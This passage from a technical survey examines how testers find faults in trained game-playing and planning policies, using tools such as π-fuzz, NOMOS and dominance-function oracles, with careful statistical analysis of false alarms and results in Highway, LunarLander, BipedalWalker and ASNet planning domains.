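1 − (1 − 0.0185)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.99%

On average, about nine of the 500 would look better than the easier state, though the number depends on how lucky the policy was in its first 50 runs. If it failed only twice, for instance, a false report is much less likely. Averaged over all possible results of those runs, the probability of a false report is still about 81%.

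These assumptions are fairly favorable to the test. Testers deliberately make small changes, so the policy's failure rate from a harder state may be barely higher than from the original. If both rates are 10% and the policy has failed five times from the original state, a single comparison is misleading about 43% of the time.

Eniser and colleagues judged 50 runs reasonable for their games based on limited experiments, and left proper confidence bounds to future work. Enişer used 30 runs. If the easier state fails in three of 30 runs, a harder state with a 20% failure rate has about a 4.4% chance of looking better in each comparison, up from 1.85% with 50 runs and the same observed failure rate for the easier state.

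This calculation shows that a report from this procedure is weak evidence unless someone repeats the comparison with more runs. It doesn't show that most of the reported bugs were false, because it assumes a policy that already does as well as possible from the state in question, and trained policies often don't.

### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose that the policy really fails 20% of the time from the easier state and 10% from the harder one, so that there is a bug to find. The tester wants to detect it with 80% probability (the power of the test). If the two rates were equal, a false report should occur at most 5% of the time. With independent runs, a standard approximation for the number needed from each state is

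*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 155

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false reports and 0.842 from the 80% power.

With 500 comparisons, the tester has to allow for 500 chances of a false report. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 500, which gives 0.01% per comparison. This replaces 1.645 with 3.719, and *n* rises to about 520. Testing one state against 500 harder ones would then take about 260,000 runs, compared with about 25,000 at 50 runs each.

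Separating the search from the final test takes far fewer runs. The tester can use the 500 rough comparisons to pick the pair with the most suspicious harder state, then run the policy 155 times from each state in that pair with new seeds. Only this last comparison counts as evidence, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The seeds must be new because the tester picked the pair for its unusual results under the old ones.

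If the trials from both states use the same seeds, a paired test can do better. It ignores seeds under which the policy succeeds from both states or fails from both. If the policy does equally well from each state, the remaining seeds should split evenly between successes from only the first state and successes from only the second, like tosses of a fair coin.

For example, suppose that over 155 shared seeds the policy fails only from the easier state on 20 seeds, only from the harder state on 4, and from both on 11. That makes 31 failures from the easier state and 15 from the harder one. If failure were equally likely from either state, the probability that at least 20 of the 24 seeds with a single failure would have it from the easier state is about 0.0008. A test that treated the runs as independent would give about 0.005, which is weaker evidence.

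A sequential test can save more runs by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. The tester can't repeat an ordinary test after every run until it gives a positive result, because each repeat adds another chance of a false positive. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s by keeping a running score that compares two explanations.

Here, one explanation is that the remaining seeds split evenly between those where the policy fails only from the easier state and those where it fails only from the harder state. The other might be that five out of six are of the first kind, as in the example above. The score starts at 1. Each seed of the first kind multiplies it by (5/6) / (1/2) = 5/3, and each of the second kind multiplies it by (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. If there is no real difference, the probability that the score reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the tester continues.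 The tester can report a bug at 20, which takes at least six seeds of the first kind, and give up if the score falls below 0.2. To keep the chance of any false report at most 1 in 20 across 500 comparisons, the limit would have to be 10,000, which takes at least 19 seeds of the first kind.

Enişer uses a simpler stopping rule to find useful states during training. The rule reports a fault only if the policy does better from the harder state under a set number of random seeds in a row, and it stops at the first exception. With three seeds in a row, this would wrongly report the two-door state only 0.1% of the time. But it would also miss most mild faults. If the policy failed from the easier state but not from the harder one under 20% of seeds, three in a row would occur 0.8% of the time. The rule is best suited to finding states from which the policy almost always does worse than from a harder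 state.

### Ten shared seeds in NOMOS

A compromise between one seed and hundreds is to use a few shared seeds and compare the number of successes. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduces NOMOS, a language in which testers can write such comparisons. A *k*-safety property is a requirement that one can check only by looking at *k* runs of a model together. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's model that refuses someone a loan should still refuse after that person's income falls. This is a 2-safety property because checking it takes two runs.

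A NOMOS specification consists of conditions on the inputs, a piece of Python code that runs the model, and a condition on the results. For LunarLander, it works as follows:

1. Take a starting state, and make an easier version by lowering the ground.
2. Choose a random seed and play the game once from each state under that seed.
3. Repeat the second step until there are ten games from each state, and count the wins.
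4. Report a violation if the original state has more wins than the easier one.

The first specification involves 20 games, so it is a 20-safety property. A second specification raises the ground instead, and is violated if the policy wins more often from the raised version.

Sharing the seed prevents chance from making the easier game harder only if the same events receive the same random numbers in both games and those numbers have the same effects. Christakis and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that a shared seed ensures this. The rule also counts even a single extra win as a violation.

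Suppose the policy wins 80% of the time from both states and the runs are independent. The two win totals are equal about 22% of the time. Otherwise each is equally likely to be higher, so the test raises a false alarm about 39% of the time. Even if the policy wins 90% of the time from the easier state and 80% from the original, as it should, the test raises a false alarm about 16% of the time. Shared seeds reduce these rates to the extent that they produce the same luck in both states, and a perfect match would eliminate false alarms. If the tester can't be sure of a match, they could require a gap of at least four wins. This would reduce the 39% rate to about 2%, but the test would miss many smaller faults.

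The NOMOS tool turns each specification into a test program. For the game policies, it drew its starting states from a pool that π-fuzz had collected over two hours. It ran 5,000 tests for each specification and repeated the whole procedure ten times. Enişer reports the average number of distinct violations for LunarLander and for BipedalWalker, the game with the two-legged robot:

| Game | Change to the starting state | Violations in 5,000 tests |
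|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | ground lowered (easier) | 124.5 |
| LunarLander | ground raised (harder) | 3,334.5 |
| BipedalWalker | ground smoothed (easier) | 290.5 |
| BipedalWalker | ground roughened (harder) | 153.0 |

Both publications call these violations bugs, but under the definition above, a violation in a game with randomness is only evidence of one.

In BipedalWalker, the robot's movements involve no chance once the terrain and the starting forces are set, so every violation is a real difference in outcome rather than sampling error. The remaining doubt is whether smoother ground is always easier.

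For LunarLander with the ground lowered, violations occurred in about 2.5% of tests, and chance could account for all of them. With the ground raised, violations occurred in about 67% of tests, and chance can't explain all of those. If the policy were never really better with the ground raised, the raised version would come out ahead in at most half of the tests. For the rate to reach 67%, the policy must really have done better with the ground raised in at least a third of the tests.

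The large gap between the two LunarLander figures may come from the pool of starting states. If the policy never wins from a start in the original version, that start can't violate the first specification, because a violation requires more wins in the original than in the easier version. It can still violate the second if the policy wins even once with the ground raised. A pool with many starts from which the policy rarely wins would therefore produce few violations of the first specification and possibly many of the second.

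But this explanation doesn't fit well with Enişer's separate finding that at least half of the policy's crashes in this game were unavoidable. If no policy can land from a start, no policy should be able to land from a harder version of it either. The two experiments may have used different states, but a rate of 67% is high enough to suggest that raising the ground may not always have made the game harder.

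A training experiment by Christakis and colleagues provides indirect evidence that some of the LunarLander violations were real faults. They trained ten policies in the usual way and ten with a modified method that regularly tested the policy and started some practice games from states with violations. They then compared the versions with the fewest violations from each training run. The modified method produced fewer violations in eight of ten comparisons and the same number in the other two, with an average of 10.9 violations compared with 16.7 for the usual method. It also reached a higher maximum reward in nine of ten runs.

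If the violations had been only bad luck, practising from those states should not have helped more than practising from any others. However, the experiment had no comparison group that practised from other difficult states, so the improvement might have come from extra practice on difficult starts in general. When Enişer later tried a similar method on three games, the benefits were less consistent.

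## How is the test run on trained game agents, and what did it find?

The most complete trial of the monotonicity test on trained agents used π-fuzz, the tool that also supplied the starting states for NOMOS. In 2022, Enişer and colleagues used π-fuzz to test one policy in each of three games. In his dissertation, Enişer repeated the experiments with slightly different settings and added running times and a training study.

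π-fuzz needs the policy's network and a simulator that can start a random game, jump to a chosen state, carry out one action and fix the seed. The only part that someone has to write for each new game is the code that makes a state easier or harder.

### Building a pool of states

The name comes from fuzzing, a software-testing technique that runs a program on a large number of randomly altered inputs. Changing the numbers in a game state at random could produce something impossible, such as two cars in the same place. π-fuzz therefore alters a state by playing a few actions from it:

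1. Put a random starting state of the game into a pool.
2. Choose a state to continue from. With probability 0.8 this is a random state from the pool, and otherwise it is a fresh start of the game.
3. Play a random number of actions from there, up to 3 in Highway and up to 25 in the other two games. With probability 0.2, draw these actions from the policy under test, whose network gives a probability for each action. Otherwise, choose them uniformly at random.
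4. Measure the distance from the resulting state to every state in the pool. Add the new state if even the nearest one is farther away than a set threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until time runs out, then test every state in the pool.

(The 2022 pseudocode swaps the two options in step 3, but its text and the dissertation agree on this order.)

Starting walks from stored states lets the pool include situations far from any normal start, even when each walk is short. Walks in Highway have to be short because random driving soon ends in a crash. Similarly, taking some actions from the policy in LunarLander helps avoid states from which landing is impossible, where no test can find an avoidable failure.

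The distance in step 4 is the ordinary Euclidean one. If the numbers *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ describe one state and *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ another, it is

√[(*v*₁ − *w*₁)² + … + (*v*ₙ − *w*ₙ)²]

For Highway, Eniser and colleagues set the threshold to 3.6 after comparing pairs of states on screen. The distance formula adds differences in variables such as position and speed regardless of their units, so a variable with a wide numerical range counts for more. Two states that differ in a small but important way can count as near-duplicates.

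### Testing each state

π-fuzz has three test oracles, and each applies the monotonicity test differently.

The probability oracle uses the repeated comparisons described in the previous section. It estimates the policy's failure rate from the test state and from up to 500 randomly tightened versions of that state, with 50 runs per estimate (30 in the dissertation). It reports a bug at the first version with a lower failure rate than the test state.

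The one-seed oracle looks for seed-bugs and needs only one run per state. If the policy succeeds from the test state under a given seed, the oracle moves on. Otherwise, it tries up to 500 tightened versions of that state under the same seed and reports a seed-bug as soon as the policy succeeds from one of them.

The extended oracle uses those successes by relaxing each solved state 500 times and recording every relaxed version from which the policy fails. It doesn't stop at the first failure, so one solved state can produce many reports. Eniser and colleagues note that one could extend the probability oracle in the same way, but it would be very slow.

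Every change in these tests is small, because a large one can make the fault impossible to detect. Suppose the policy crashes in 15% of runs from some state where the best driver would crash in 1%. To expose the fault, the tester needs a harder state from which the policy crashes in less than 15% of runs. With one more car on the road, the best driver might crash in 3% of runs, so the policy could still crash in less than 15%. With five more cars, the best driver might crash in 20%. No policy could then crash in less than 15% of runs, so the comparison couldn't reveal the fault, however many runs the tester did.

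For the same reason, each of π-fuzz's 500 attempts starts from the original test state and makes a single random change, such as adding one car. If that car makes a crash unavoidable, the policy fails from the harder state too and the oracle reports nothing. A badly chosen tightening therefore wastes runs but doesn't cause a false alarm.

### The three games

Eniser and colleagues trained the policies with two standard reinforcement learning methods, in which a network learns from rewards. DQN learns to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring, while PPO adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

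| Game | Training | Average reward | Best possible reward | Easier state | Harder state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | DQN, 20,000 games | 21 | about 30 | remove a random car ahead | add a car at a safe distance |
| LunarLander | PPO, 1 million games | 175 (205 in the dissertation) | about 200 or slightly more | lower the ground | raise the ground, up to a safe height |
| BipedalWalker | PPO, 1 million games | 302 | slightly over 300 | smooth the terrain | roughen the terrain |

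In Highway, the policy can change to the left or right lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The left lane is fast and the right lane is slow. Reaching the end of the road earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, but rewards shrink by 5% with every step. A best possible reward of 30 therefore means reaching the end in about 24 steps.

The policy's average score of 21 doesn't show how often it crashes. A policy that always arrived safely after 30 steps would score about 21, and so might a faster one that sometimes crashed.

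In LunarLander, the policy can fire the bottom engine, fire either side engine, or do nothing, and it fails if the craft's body touches the ground. The BipedalWalker policy sets the force on each of the robot's four joints and fails if the robot falls. Its average reward is close to the game's maximum, so judged by score alone, it has almost no flaws.

Lower or smoother ground is probably easier, but not provably so. Removing a car from Highway is the soundest of the three relaxations.

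### Nearly all the bugs in Highway

Eniser and colleagues repeated each experiment eight times, with a limit of 24 hours per repetition. Highway was the only game in which they could compute the best possible policy's results, so they used it to measure how many faults the oracles missed. For seed-bugs, their "perfect" oracle searches every possible course of the game from a state under the given seed, and reports a seed-bug if the policy fails but at least one course succeeds. For bugs, it compares the policy's failure probability with the lowest achievable one.

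The average number of faults in each version of the experiment was:

| Oracle | 2022 | Dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| probability oracle | 553.2 | 631.6 |
| perfect oracle for bugs | 588.7 | 650.1 |
| one-seed oracle | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| perfect oracle for seed-bugs | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| "do not change the decision" rule | 40.3 | 38.5 |

In 2022, the probability oracle's total was 94% of the perfect oracle's, and the one-seed oracle's was 89%. In the dissertation, the figures are 97% and 90%, respectively. These are strong results for a method that has no access to the best policy.

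The probability oracle reports about eight times as many faults as the one-seed oracle because it runs the policy many times from each state. If the policy crashes from a state in 20% of runs, the run with the single seed will usually not crash, and the one-seed oracle then skips the state.

Based on the running times in the dissertation, the Highway pool can have held only about 1,200 states, so more than half of them were bugs. A well-trained policy can still have this many bugs because a state counts as one even if the policy fails from it only slightly more often than the best policy would, and because random walks had put the car in positions that a competent driver might seldom reach.

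The rule in the last row stands in for earlier tests of driving networks, which check single decisions. Under this rule, a policy that succeeds from a harder state should choose the same first action from the easier one, and a different action counts as a fault. Eniser and colleagues counted only the rule's correct reports, not its false alarms, and the rule still found little more than half as many seed-bugs as the monotonicity test. It misses every case in which the policy starts with the same action in both states and goes wrong later.

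Eniser and colleagues also tried an oracle that reports every failure. It catches every seed-bug in the pool but also flags unavoidable crashes. They say it produced many false alarms in Highway but don't give a number.

In the dissertation's Highway experiment, the extended oracle found about 16,000 seed-bugs, far more than any of these totals and an average of more than 13 per state in the pool. Many of these reports probably describe the same weakness, since the relaxed versions of one state differ only slightly and don't have to pass the distance filter.

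### LunarLander and BipedalWalker

In LunarLander, the one-seed oracle found an average of 59.1 seed-bugs in 2022 and 34.6 in the dissertation. The later policy was better (average reward 205 instead of 175), so one would hope for a lower number. But Enişer also raised the distance threshold from 0.6 to 0.65, which may have kept some faulty states out of the pool. The extended oracle added about 17,000.

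In LunarLander, unlike in Highway, the probability oracle found only slightly more than the one-seed oracle. This is probably because chance events matter less in LunarLander. Small variations in thrust rarely decide whether a landing succeeds, whereas a car that pulls onto the road at the wrong moment can easily cause a crash. The result also fits the earlier finding that 98% of the seed-bugs in LunarLander appeared to be bugs.

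Counting every failure gave a much higher number, but at least half of those failures were the unavoidable crashes described in the first section. Enişer's 15-minute search can prove a crash unavoidable only by trying every sequence of actions. With four actions per step, there are about a million sequences of 10 steps and about a trillion of 20, so the search can finish only if most sequences soon end in a crash. The true share of unavoidable failures may therefore be well above half.

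Enişer concludes that the oracles are "close to perfect" in the two games where they could be checked, Highway and LunarLander, though the search in LunarLander was limited. The evidence supports this only for Highway. In LunarLander, the search left the other failures unresolved, and the raw failures far outnumbered the reported seed-bugs, so the monotonicity test may have missed many avoidable crashes. Enişer makes this claim only for Highway in the 2022 version.

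In BipedalWalker, both versions report an average of 13.3 seed-bugs, and the dissertation gives the pool size as about 700 states. So when started from some states, the policy with the near-maximal score falls, even though it stays up on a rougher version of the same terrain. This game has no chance events during a run, so the probability oracle would give the same result as the one-seed oracle, and Eniser and colleagues didn't run it.

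### What the distance filter and the guided walks changed

Eniser and colleagues also switched off the distance filter and the policy-guided walks to see what each contributed. The average number of seed-bugs that the one-seed oracle found in each setting, with the 2022 figure before the slash and the dissertation's after it, was:

| Game | Filter, some guided walks | Filter, random walks only | No filter, some guided walks | No filter, random walks only |
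|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 71.2 / 73.5 | 66.5 / 50.5 | 96.2 / 116.5 | 98.0 / 90.7 |
| LunarLander | 59.1 / 34.6 | 22.5 / 15.3 | 336.2 / 261.0 | 198.7 / 167.2 |
| BipedalWalker | 13.3 / 13.3 | 13.8 / 13.0 | 12.8 / 14.5 | 19.1 / 13.7 |

Guided walks clearly help in LunarLander. With the filter on, they more than doubled the number of seed-bugs in both versions, even though the policy chose the actions in only one walk out of five. Without the filter, random walks alone found slightly more seed-bugs in Highway and about 50% more in BipedalWalker, so the 2022 figures don't support Enişer's statement that guided walks help in all three games. With only eight repetitions and no measure of spread in the table, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

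The filter sharply reduces the number of seed-bugs in LunarLander and has a smaller effect in the other games, but the remaining states are more varied. In the dissertation's LunarLander experiment, the two most similar faulty states found without the filter were only 0.029 apart, so the total of 261 includes near-duplicates. With the filter, no two were closer than about 0.7, and the average distance between faulty states rose from 1.0 to 1.6.

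The better setting depends on the tester's goal. Enişer suggests that many faulty states are useful for retraining a policy, while varied states give more confidence that the tests have covered the game.

### How long it takes

The filter accounts for most of the running time. In Enişer's Highway experiment, adding one state to the pool took about 73 seconds on average with the filter and about a thousandth of a second without it. The difference grows as the pool fills, because fewer new states are far enough from all those already in it. Each new state took about 82 seconds in LunarLander and about 120 seconds in BipedalWalker.

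Neither version gives the number of states in the unfiltered pools, so it is unclear how many of the extra seed-bugs came from testing more states and how many from allowing similar ones.

Testing a state takes much less time than finding one, as the dissertation's average times in seconds per state show:

| Oracle | Highway | LunarLander | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-seed oracle | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
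| probability oracle | 10.1 | 10.1 | not needed |
| one-seed oracle, then probability check | 0.6 | 1.4 | not needed |

For a pool of 1,200 Highway states, the one-seed oracle takes eight minutes and the probability oracle takes a little over three hours. Both times are short compared with the 24 hours spent filling the pool.

The combination in the last row runs the one-seed oracle first, then compares failure rates only for the pairs of states that oracle flags. In LunarLander, this takes about a seventh of the probability oracle's time and finds nearly as many bugs. In Highway, it is even faster but misses most of the bugs, because it doesn't retest states that the policy happened to solve under the one seed.

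### Did anyone check the reported bugs another way?

The perfect oracle for seed-bugs in Highway is the best independent check of the monotonicity test, because it searches directly for a successful course of the game and involves no sampling. However, Eniser and colleagues compare only how many seed-bugs each oracle found. They rely on their proof to guarantee that the perfect oracle also finds every seed-bug the monotonicity test finds. This holds if removing a car makes the game easier under every seed. It can fail if removing the car shifts the random numbers and a new car appears elsewhere. Comparing the two lists of seed-bugs state by state would have shown whether this ever happened.

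For bugs in Highway, the evidence is also a comparison of totals, but it gives some information about false alarms. As the previous section showed, comparing one state with 500 others on a few dozen runs each can easily produce a false bug. In the dissertation, the perfect oracle marked 650 of roughly 1,200 states as bugs, leaving about 550 others. The probability oracle marked 632, whereas it would have marked more than 900 if it had caught nearly all the real bugs and also raised false alarms on most of the other states.

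False alarms may have been rarer than in the worked example because chance can cause one only when the policy fails at least once from the easier state and the crash is avoidable. If the policy fails in none of its 30 runs from a state, no harder state can look better. If it always fails because the crash is unavoidable, it also always fails from harder states.

Still, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. An oracle that missed 100 of the 650 bugs and added 82 false ones would also have reported 632. The perfect oracle for bugs may also be wrong, because neither version explains how it obtains the policy's failure probability. If it used sample runs, bad luck could make a policy look worse than the best one, and some of the 650 bugs would be false.

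In the other two games, nobody checked the reported faults independently. Enişer's search in LunarLander covered the states from which the policy failed, but he gives no separate result for those the monotonicity test reported. The 98% figure comes from further sample runs and supports the claim that the policy did worse on lower ground, but not the claim that lower ground is easier. In BipedalWalker, as with the NOMOS results, the remaining doubt is whether smoother terrain is easier. The extended oracle's thousands of reports are the least certain, even in Highway, because the perfect oracle checked only the states in the pool.

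Replaying the successful actions from the easier state, as described earlier, could have settled many of these cases with little effort. Neither version mentions doing this.

Enişer discusses three other threats to the results: the choice of games, the quality of the policies and the choice of changes to the states. He defends the choice of games by saying that two are widely used and that the set includes both deterministic and random ones. He says all the policies were well trained. He defends the changes by arguing that making obstacles easier to avoid takes hardly any knowledge of a game, and that he added obstacles only at a safe distance. These answers are reasonable for games about avoiding obstacles, but all three games are of that kind, and he tested only one policy per game in each version of the experiment.

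The researchers who proposed the test also set up all the oracles in the π-fuzz experiments, so it would help if another group repeated the work. Eniser and colleagues published the software so that others can rerun the 2022 experiments. But *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025), which re-examines a different tool for testing policies, notes that few studies compare the existing techniques.

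### Training on the faults

If the reported states show real weaknesses, practising from them should improve the policy. Enişer tried this in all three games. He first used π-fuzz to collect varied states and relaxed each one to form a pair. He then trained new policies, pausing at regular intervals to test them on these pairs with the several-seeds-in-a-row rule from the previous section. He added each easier state on which a policy failed this test to a list, and started some of the later practice games from states on that list.

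Too many games from such states could keep a policy from learning the ordinary game, so the probability of using one depends on how training is going:

*p* = α × (1 − |slope|)

The slope measures how quickly the policy's reward is changing, after smoothing and scaling, and its absolute value lies between 0 and 1. Enişer set α to 0.5, so half of the practice games start from a listed state when the reward is steady, and 30% do when the slope is 0.4. More recent faults are more likely to be chosen, but old ones stay on the list so that the policy keeps what it has learned from them.

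Enişer trained with six random seeds and compared the number of faults in policies with similar rewards. In Highway, the new method reduced faults without lowering reward. In LunarLander, it did so only when he also allowed policies with rewards up to 3% below the best from normal training. In BipedalWalker, it made no difference. He concludes that no single choice of settings worked well in every game.

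The comparison also somewhat favours the new method. Enişer left out the new method's training runs that never matched the best reward from normal training with the same seed, so a run wouldn't count against the method if practising on faults kept the policy from reaching that reward. At equal reward, he took the lowest number of faults among all saved policies that qualified. Normal training usually has only one such policy, its best, while the new method may have several, and the lowest of several numbers tends to be lower by chance alone.

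## Can easier and harder states be found automatically?

Eniser and colleagues wrote the relaxations for these games by hand, and some may not make a state easier. Jan Eisenhut, Álvaro Torralba and colleagues automate this work in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023). Their program takes a description of the task and works out which states are easier than others and by how much, and it never overestimates the difference. This is possible because they test policies for classical planning, where a complete description exists and nothing happens by chance.

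### Plans and what they cost

A classical planning task describes the world with a set of variables, each with a finite list of possible values. A state gives every variable a value. An action has a precondition (values that some variables must have before the action is possible), an effect (values that it gives to some variables) and a cost. The goal specifies values for some variables. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a state to the goal.

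Suppose a robot has to carry two parcels from a shelf to a desk. One variable records whether the robot is at the shelf or the desk. Each parcel also has a variable, with the values "on the shelf", "on the robot" and "on the desk". Loading or unloading a parcel has a cost of 1. Driving between the shelf and the desk has a cost of 3 by a short corridor and 4 by a long one. If the robot starts at the desk and both parcels are on the shelf, the lowest-cost plan is to drive to the shelf (3), load both parcels (2), drive back (3) and unload them (2), for a total cost of 10.

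The value *h*\*(*s*) is the minimum cost of a plan from a state *s*, and is infinite if no plan exists. C(π, *s*) is the cost of following the policy π from *s*, and is infinite if π never reaches the goal. A state *t* is a bug if C(π, *t*) > *h*\*(*t*), which means that from *t* the policy either misses a goal it could have reached or reaches it at a higher cost than necessary. Steinmetz and colleagues (2022) introduced this definition in *Debugging a Policy*.

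Because nothing is random, a single run from each state gives C(π, *s*) exactly. The best possible result, *h*\*, is again hard to compute, because it requires solving the planning problem that the policy was trained to avoid.

### Matching moves

The oldest way to show that one state is at least as easy as another is to find a simulation relation, which Robin Milner introduced in 1971 to compare programs. A state *t* simulates *s* if *t* satisfies the goal whenever *s* does, and every action possible from *s* is also possible from *t* and leads to a state that simulates the one reached from *s*. Every plan for *s* then also works from *t*, as in the argument about copying the actions.

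A program can find such pairs by elimination. It starts by assuming that every state simulates every other, except for pairs that break the rule about the goal. It then removes each pair where one state has a move that the other can't match. Each removal may break other matches, so the program repeats the check until nothing changes. The remaining pairs form the simulation relation.

Simulation is too strict for many easy comparisons. Suppose a parcel is on the shelf in *s* and already on the robot in *t*. Any plan from *s* has to load the parcel, but that action is impossible from *t*, so *t* doesn't simulate *s* even though *t* is clearly easier.

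Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues therefore use dominance functions, which Torralba had developed in 2017. A dominance function *D* gives each pair of states a number that satisfies

*D*(*s*, *t*) ≤ *h*\*(*s*) − *h*\*(*t*)

whenever *s* has a plan. It is a guaranteed lower limit on how much cheaper *t* is to solve than *s*, and the plan from *t* may use completely different actions. For example:

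- If *D*(*s*, *t*) = 3, then *t* is at least 3 cheaper than *s*.
- If *D*(*s*, *t*) = 0, then *t* is no more expensive than *s*.
- If *D*(*s*, *t*) = −2, then *t* may be more expensive than *s*, but by at most 2.
- If *D*(*s*, *t*) = −∞, the function gives no information about the pair.

### Adding up the parts

To find these numbers without knowing *h*\*, the program again matches moves, but now it keeps track of their costs. Take any action from *s* that costs *a* and leads to *s*′. From *t*, there must be a reply that costs *b* and leads to some *t*′, with

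*D*(*s*, *t*) ≤ *D*(*s*′, *t*′) + *a* − *b*

The reply may be to do nothing, in which case *b* is 0 and *t*′ is *t*. If *s* already satisfies the goal, *t* must satisfy it too and *D*(*s*, *t*) can't be above 0. If we follow the lowest-cost plan from *s* and make the matching reply from *t* at each step, the replies reach the goal by the time the plan does, and their total cost is lower by at least *D*(*s*, *t*). The program starts with high values of *D* and lowers them until every move has a suitable reply.

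For the parcel on the shelf in *s* and on the robot in *t*, the number is 1. When the plan from *s* loads the parcel, the reply from *t* is to do nothing, which saves 1, and the parcel is then on the robot in both. If the parcel were already on the desk in *t*, the reply would also skip the unloading, and the number would be 2.

Checking every pair of states is impossible for all but tiny tasks. Twenty variables with ten values each already give 10²⁰ states. The program therefore divides the variables into groups and computes a separate function for each group. It then adds the results:

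*D*(*s*, *t*) = *D*₁(*s*₁, *t*₁) + … + *D*ₖ(*s*ₖ, *t*ₖ)

Here *s*₁ is the part of *s* that concerns the first group of variables, and so on. The method chooses the functions together so that their sum never exceeds the true difference. It does this once, before testing starts, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the groups. Comparing two states afterwards takes only a few additions.

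In the parcel task, let *s* be the start state, with both parcels on the shelf, and let *t* be a state with one parcel on the robot and the other on the desk. The robot is at the desk in both. With each variable in its own group, the sum is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The true difference is 9, because finishing the task costs 10 from *s* but only 1 from *t*, where the robot just has to unload one parcel. The sum misses the two drives because the robot needs them only if a parcel is still on the shelf, and that dependence can't be seen from any single variable.

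Larger groups capture more of these connections but take longer to analyse. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues limit each group to 10,000 possible moves, and report that a higher limit took more time but added little information.

### When a difference in cost proves a fault

Suppose the policy reaches the goal from *s*, and *D*(*s*, *t*) is not −∞. The cheapest plan from *s* costs no more than what the policy paid there, so

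*h*\*(*t*) ≤ *h*\*(*s*) − *D*(*s*, *t*) ≤ C(π, *s*) − *D*(*s*, *t*)

If C(π, *t*) is larger than the expression on the right, it is also larger than *h*\*(*t*), and *t* is a bug.

In the parcel task, the optimal cost from *t* is at least 3 lower than from *s*. Suppose the policy's plan from *s* costs 10. Its plan from *t* costs 9 and drives the parcel to the shelf, unloads it, loads it again, drives back and unloads it. A plan from *t* that costs 10 − 3 = 7 or less must exist, so *t* is a bug. The copied plan costs exactly 7, even though it makes an unnecessary trip to the shelf and back before unloading the parcel.

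A plain monotonicity test would have missed this bug because the policy did better from the easier state. Hand-made relaxations like those in the games correspond to a function with only two values, 0 for an easier state and −∞ for any other state. With 0 in place of 3, the test would report a bug only if the policy's cost from *t* exceeded 10.

The criterion also works with a negative number, and the bug may then be at the harder state. Suppose the task has two more parcels. In *s*, they are already on the desk, while in *t* they are still on the robot, which is standing at the desk. Unloading them has a cost of 2 and turns *t* into *s*, so the lowest possible cost from *t* is at most 2 higher than from *s*. If the policy's cost is 10 from *s* and 13 from *t*, perhaps because it took the long corridor once, then *t* is a bug, because a plan with cost 12 exists. If its cost from *t* is 12,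 the test gives no verdict. In this example the policy has done nothing wrong, since 12 is the lowest possible cost.

### Changing one variable

Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues build two kinds of test oracle on this criterion. The first, state morphing, closely follows π-fuzz. It takes a test state *t*, lists all states that differ from it in exactly one variable, and discards every state *s* for which *D*(*s*, *t*) is −∞. It then chooses up to ten of the rest at random, runs the policy from each and applies the criterion.

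In state *t*, one parcel is on the robot and one is on the desk. One possible change is to put the robot's parcel back on the shelf, which raises the lowest possible cost by at least 1. If the policy's cost from the changed state is 8, and this is the lowest possible, then there must be a plan from *t* that costs at most 7. The oracle therefore reports *t* if the policy's cost from *t* is 9.

It helps to change only one variable because the change then affects only one group, and any group that gives −∞ makes the whole sum −∞. The changed state may never occur in the real task, but that doesn't matter because the bug is at *t*.

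The oracle also saves time by stopping a run from *s* when its cost reaches C(π, *t*) + *D*(*s*, *t*), which is 9 + 1 = 10 in the example, because the run can prove something only if its cost is below that sum. If the policy never reaches the goal from *t*, the oracle sets no limit, because any plan from *s*, whatever its cost, shows that *t* has a plan too.

### Keeping limits on plan cost

Running a large network is slow, and state morphing needs up to ten new runs for each test state. The second kind of oracle, called bound maintenance, reuses existing runs. For each state, it stores an upper limit on the cost of the lowest-cost plan. This limit starts at infinity. If the policy reaches the goal from that state at a cost of 10, the limit drops to 10.

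The oracle then compares the new state with all the earlier ones. If *s* has a limit of 10, *t* gets a limit of 10 − *D*(*s*, *t*), and a low limit for *t* can lower the limit for *s* in the same way. When a state's limit falls below the policy's cost for that state, the oracle flags the state as a bug. A state that passed at first can therefore be flagged much later.

The tests can also use states in the middle of a run. If the policy starts at *t* and passes through a state *r* that is a bug, then *t* is also a bug, because one could follow the policy as far as *r* and then switch to a better plan.

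Limits can also come from a search for plans. Suppose that B is at least 3 and at most 5 cheaper than A, and that C is at most 2 more expensive than B. The limits might develop as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy pays | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Limit after comparing the runs | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Limit after a search finds a plan of cost 4 from B | 9 | 4 | 6 |

Comparing the three runs shows that B and C are bugs. The search then lowers the limit for A to 4 + 5 = 9, which makes A a bug too, even though nobody searched from A and neither of the other runs gave evidence against it.

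Without search, the oracle can only find states where the policy does badly compared with its own results elsewhere, so it can miss a policy that makes the same mistake everywhere. In the example with four parcels, a policy that always takes the long corridor has a cost of 12 from *s* instead of 10, and 14 from *t* instead of 12. The two costs differ by exactly the permitted 2, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. A search that finds the short corridor from either state shows that both costs are too high.

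Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues add an optional search of up to 1,000 steps from each test state, in which the oracle compares every state it visits with those already known. The oracle can also call a separate planning tool when its own methods find nothing, and pass any improved limit on to other states.

### Results in nine planning domains

The policies in their experiment are ASNets, neural networks designed for planning. A domain is a family of similar tasks, such as delivering packages by truck, and an ASNet learns one policy that works on tasks of different sizes within it. The experiment covered 195 tasks from nine domains, and in each task the policy could reach the goal from the normal start. They left out a tenth domain, Spanner, because neither they nor Steinmetz and colleagues had found any bugs there.

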